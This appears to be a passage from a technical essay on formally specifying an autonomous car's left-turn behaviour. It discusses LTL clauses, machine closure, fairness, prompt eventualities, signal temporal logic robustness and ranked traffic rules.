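The deadline makes this a safety property. It excludes the car that waits for the thousandth green light, if some earlier opportunity lasts at least three seconds.

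A car could evade the clause by stopping in the lane for a day before it reaches the line, because it has no opportunity to turn there. To prevent this, a step should also count as wasted if a turn is pending and the car is stopped in the lane short of the line with nothing in front of it.

### Clause 4: no further left turn without a new request

G(begin → pending)

After a turn begins, "pending" is false until somebody asks again, so the car that circles the block now fails the requirement. Two requests made before a turn count as one, like two presses of a lift button.

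The same clause without the extra variable is (¬begin W request) ∧ G(begin → X(¬begin W request)). It needs weak until (W) because strong until (U) would require the passenger to keep asking for left turns forever.

### Clauses against controllers

The table applies when requests can come at any time, the assumption in clause 2 holds, and every turn succeeds unless the controller stops the car.

| Controller | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 |
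|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns whenever it reaches the line, without looking | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Turns once a minute, or at ever longer intervals | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Turns once per request, without looking | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Parks short of the line, at once or after seeing a pedestrian | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Begins the turn and stops halfway for ever | holds | fails | holds | holds |
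| Answers each request at the thousandth green light | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Circles the block, turning on green with a clear road | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Spends a day elsewhere after each request, then turns | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Turns once per request, at the first opportunity | holds | holds | holds | holds |

For each clause, there is a controller that fails only that one, so none of the four is redundant.

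The car that spends a day elsewhere satisfies the requirement because clause 3 penalises only waiting in the lane. A time limit on the whole trip would exclude it. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives "reach destination in at most 10 min" as a typical requirement.

### Testing whether a controller can satisfy all four

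The controller in the last row shows that the specification is realizable. After a request, it drives to the line, waits, and begins the turn at the first step when the light is green and the road is clear. It then finishes the turn and waits for the next request. As long as it can respond to the light within the same step, it satisfies clauses 1, 3 and 4 whatever the light and traffic do. Only clause 2 depends on their behavior. With memory variables for a pending request and an unfinished turn, and a counter up to 30, the specification also fits the GR(1) form.

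Suppose clause 3 said "begin within 30 steps of the request". If the light stayed red for all 30 steps, the car would have to break either clause 1 or the deadline, so no controller can guarantee both. A deadline of a million steps would fail in the same way, even under a fairness assumption, which sets no limit on the wait for green.

A passenger would still like a promise that starts from the request, and an engineer can give one if the wait at the light also has a known limit. This promise follows the bounded response pattern, "whenever p holds, q holds within k time units". *Bounded Response*, an entry in a catalogue of requirement patterns, gives the example of a machine that must report a malfunction within 11 time units. The limits for successive stages add up. If the car reaches the line within 100 steps, the signal gives it a clear green within another 900, the car begins within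 30, and the turn takes 40, then the car is in the road on the left within 1,070 steps, or 107 seconds. Whoever runs the traffic signal has to supply the figure of 900.

Several assumptions remain:

- While the car waits at the line, a green light and a clear road eventually coincide.
- A car that keeps driving along the lane reaches the line, and a car that keeps driving through its turn completes it.
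- Nobody drives faster than "clear" allows for, and nobody steps into the road once the turn has begun.
- The sensors report lights, cars, pedestrians and the car's own position correctly.

The first two support clause 2, and the engineer has to word them so that the controller cannot make them fail. The last two matter more for people's safety. If a sensor misses a pedestrian, the software can evaluate "clear" as true when the road is not clear, and the car can hit somebody without the software detecting a violation of any clause.

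### Safe runs that can no longer reach the goal

A specification can combine reasonable safety and liveness clauses and still let a robot go wrong without breaking a rule. *Machine Closure* (2020) describes an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and must reach the top right. It may move only up or right, and part of the grid near the top is forbidden.

Suppose the grid has columns and rows numbered 0 to 4, and the forbidden cells are (2,3) and (2,4). An agent that goes up to (0,3) has obeyed every safety rule. From there it can reach only (1,3), (0,4) and (1,4), because the forbidden cells block the way to the right and it may not go back down. It can stay there safely forever, but it will never reach (4,4).

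Machine closure is the property that rules this out. A safety property S and a second property L form a machine-closed pair if every finite run that satisfies S is the beginning of some infinite run that satisfies both S and L. In symbols,

Prefixes(S) = Prefixes(S ∩ L).

*An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) mentions that other researchers call the same property "feasibility". The condition for a non-conflicting controller has the same form, with the controller's traces in place of S and the environment's liveness assumptions in place of L.

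Together, "after a right turn, never turn left" and "eventually turn left" rule out a right turn at step 1, which neither forbids on its own, so the pair is not machine closed. Critics of Alpern and Schneider's definitions, quoted in *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, regarded this as an anomaly because they thought a liveness property should restrict only infinite behaviour. The reply accepts that most reasonable specifications will be machine closed.

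The repair is to add the hidden prohibition, "no right turn before the first left turn", to the safety part. This makes the pair machine closed and leaves the permitted infinite traces unchanged. Such a repair is always possible because the set P̄ in Alpern and Schneider's proof already contains every such prohibition.

The four left-turn clauses have no such gap. With clauses 1, 3 and 4 as S and clause 2 as L, after any finite run that satisfies S, the light could still turn green, the road could clear and the car could make its turn. But machine closure requires only that some continuation exist, even if it depends on the environment. The version with a deadline counted from the request is also machine closed, since the light could turn green just in time after 29 red steps. It is still unrealizable, because the controller cannot make the light turn green.

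#### Liveness as fairness

Designers can avoid the problem by describing which steps the system may take and then adding only fairness conditions on those steps. Abadi and Lamport use two kinds, weak and strong. Weak fairness means that an action that stays possible forever happens infinitely often. Strong fairness requires the same of any action that is possible infinitely often, even if not continuously.

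Only strong fairness is useful at a traffic light. No working light stays green for ever, so the car is never permanently able to start a turn, and it can satisfy weak fairness without ever turning. Strong fairness would require the car to take infinitely many of its opportunities to turn.

*A liveness example in TLA+* shows how easily such conditions go wrong. It uses TLA+, Lamport's specification language, to describe a lift that should always eventually visit each of three floors. With weak fairness for moving up and down, the model checker found a run in which the lift travels between floors 1 and 2 for ever. Strong fairness for "move up" did not help, because the lift was already moving up from floor 1 infinitely often. The specification worked only with a separate condition for each floor. Like a car that circles the block, the lift satisfied "always eventually" by repeating the required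 action in a way the specification was not meant to allow.

#### Synthesis that looks ahead

An algorithm can also find the dead ends before the robot moves. Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010), in *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that many robot specifications, such as reaching a place while avoiding obstacles, combine a complex safety part with a simple goal. Their tool first computes the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action that keeps the robot safe. It then searches within that strategy for a way to reach the goal.

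On the 5 × 5 grid, the first stage would keep 23 cells, all except the two forbidden ones. The second would identify the 19 from which the goal is reachable, and a controller that starts in one of these can avoid the other four. The method needs a map, however, because an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells cannot tell that (0,3) is a dead end.

### Alternatives to a fixed deadline

The 30-step limit in clause 3 is arbitrary. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit a wait without choosing a number, or to specify what should happen when the robot exceeds the limit.

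#### Prompt eventualities

Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi add an operator Fₚ, "prompt-eventually", in *From Liveness to Promptness*. A system satisfies a formula with Fₚ if, for some number k, every prompt eventuality comes true within k steps on all the system's traces. Promptness is a property of a whole system because the same k must work for every trace. On a single trace, anything that happens does so after some finite number of steps.

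To check such formulas, the method adds an extra proposition that colours each step black or white. The colour must change infinitely often, and each prompt eventuality must come true by the end of the next single-colour block or immediately after it. Ordinary LTL can express both conditions. In synthesis, the controller chooses the colours as well as the actions. If it has n states, the loop argument that limits the wait for GF turn left also shows that no block can last longer than n + 1 steps, so every wait is at most 2n + 2 steps. In theory, neither synthesis nor model checking becomes harder than for LTL.

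If clause 2 used Fₚ for both its eventualities, no controller could satisfy it under the fairness assumption above, because the light could stay red for longer than any given k. The assumption therefore has to be prompt too. The question is then whether a limit on the light's delay guarantees a limit on the car's.

Even so, promptness is a weak requirement. It excludes the car whose turns come at ever longer intervals, but if the light gives the car an opportunity to turn at least every 900 steps, the car that waits for the thousandth opportunity still counts as prompt, because it turns within 900,000 steps, or 25 hours.

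*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) takes a more gradual approach, giving each formula a value between 0 and 1 that falls the longer an eventuality takes. If the value shrinks by 1% per step, at ten steps per second, a turn after three seconds scores about 0.74 and one after a minute about 0.002.

#### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) measures time in seconds and works directly with quantities such as speed and distance. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, define its operators with time intervals. F₍a,b₎ p holds at time t if p holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G₍a,b₎ p holds if p holds throughout that interval. In this notation, clause 3 is roughly

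G F₍0,3₎ ¬wasted,

which is "always eventually" with a limit of three seconds. Unlike a limit in steps, it stays the same if an engineer makes the controller run faster.

STL also gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "always", the value is the lowest margin during the interval, and for "eventually" it is the highest. For "and", it is the lower of the values for the two parts.

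Suppose a car must stay more than 2 metres from every pedestrian for a minute and, within that minute, come within 1 metre of a target point in the road on the left.

| Run | Closest to a pedestrian | Closest to the target | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns carefully | 2.5 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 |
| Stays at the line | 2.5 m | 15 m | −14 |
| Turns through a group of pedestrians | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | −1.5 |

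Robustness helps a computer improve a plan because it shows how far the plan is from success. Parameshwaran and Wang first use NuSMV to check the negation of "reach the goal and avoid the obstacles", so the counterexample it returns is a path that does both. A second program then computes accelerations that follow this path while keeping the robustness above a minimum.

Ranking failures by this number can give badly wrong results. The car that drives through the pedestrians scores better than the one that stays at the line, because the formula gives a metre too close to a person the same weight as a metre short of the target.

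#### Ranked rules and least violation

Engineers can prevent this by ranking the rules. A least-violation controller breaks the most important rule as little as possible. Among controllers that tie on that rule, it breaks the second as little as possible, and so on. If the pedestrian rule comes first, the car at the line ranks above the car that drives through the group, and the careful car ranks above both. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that ranks clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit.

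Ranking also avoids a fault in the driving study's scores, where a car that never moves ties with one that turns left at every second step. But if every safety rule ranked above every rule about movement, the stationary car would win.

A ranking is most useful when no controller can satisfy every rule. Suppose the light is stuck on red, and the rules, from highest priority to lowest, are to keep clear of other road users, to obey the light and to make each requested left turn within ten minutes. The car then waits at the line forever. If making the turn outranks obeying the light, the car turns on red before the ten minutes are up, provided the road is clear. Choosing between these rankings is a matter for traffic law. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, there is no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow complex and possibly prioritised traffic rules.

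A strict ranking also has a drawback, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. A car might wait an hour to avoid passing a pedestrian at 1.99 metres instead of 2.

### Whether an unlimited "eventually" is worth specifying

Clause 2 still contains an unbounded "eventually", so one could object that it allows any delay. *From Liveness to Promptness* raises this concern, saying that a liveness property is often unacceptable unless the wait can be bounded. Henzinger makes a related distinction between something good happening "eventually" and happening "soon", and a passenger wants the left turn soon.

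Abadi and Lamport explain that a system can satisfy its safety properties by working properly for a while and then freezing for ever. The argument for an unlimited "eventually" is that it excludes such systems without requiring any knowledge of how long things take. A model checker can find the loop in which the car stands halfway through its turn, whether the turn should take four seconds or forty. If the requirement set a time limit that was too short, the model checker would also report good controllers that are merely slow.

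An unlimited "eventually" stands in for a deadline that nobody can state yet. A deadline would make it redundant, since it excludes long delays as well as freezing, but a deadline needs a number. *From Liveness to Promptness* points out that the right number may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or may change when the system does. A very large number can also make the specification too big to check.

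A deadline in seconds still relies on a liveness property, namely that time advances without limit. Abadi and Lamport treat time as an ordinary variable called "now" and warn that a specification may then stop time by accident. For example, an engineer might write the deadline as a rule that the clock may not pass three seconds until the turn has begun. If a red light prevents the car from starting the turn, the clock stops before the deadline passes, so the car never misses it.

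Henzinger accepts the dependence on time but draws the opposite conclusion. He defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Time does not stop in practice, so an engineer can assume this condition and treat a deadline much like any other safety property. This seems the better view for a finished car on a real road, since a tester with a stopwatch can detect a missed deadline, but no test can run long enough to show that an "eventually" requirement has been violated.

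During design, the version without a deadline is still useful for delays that the controller does not cause. Clause 2 covers these delays, which come from red lights, short gaps in traffic and pedestrians. A deadline there would be realizable only if someone could also guarantee how long the delays last. Clause 3 limits how long the car may wait when it could turn, and the controller can always meet that limit.
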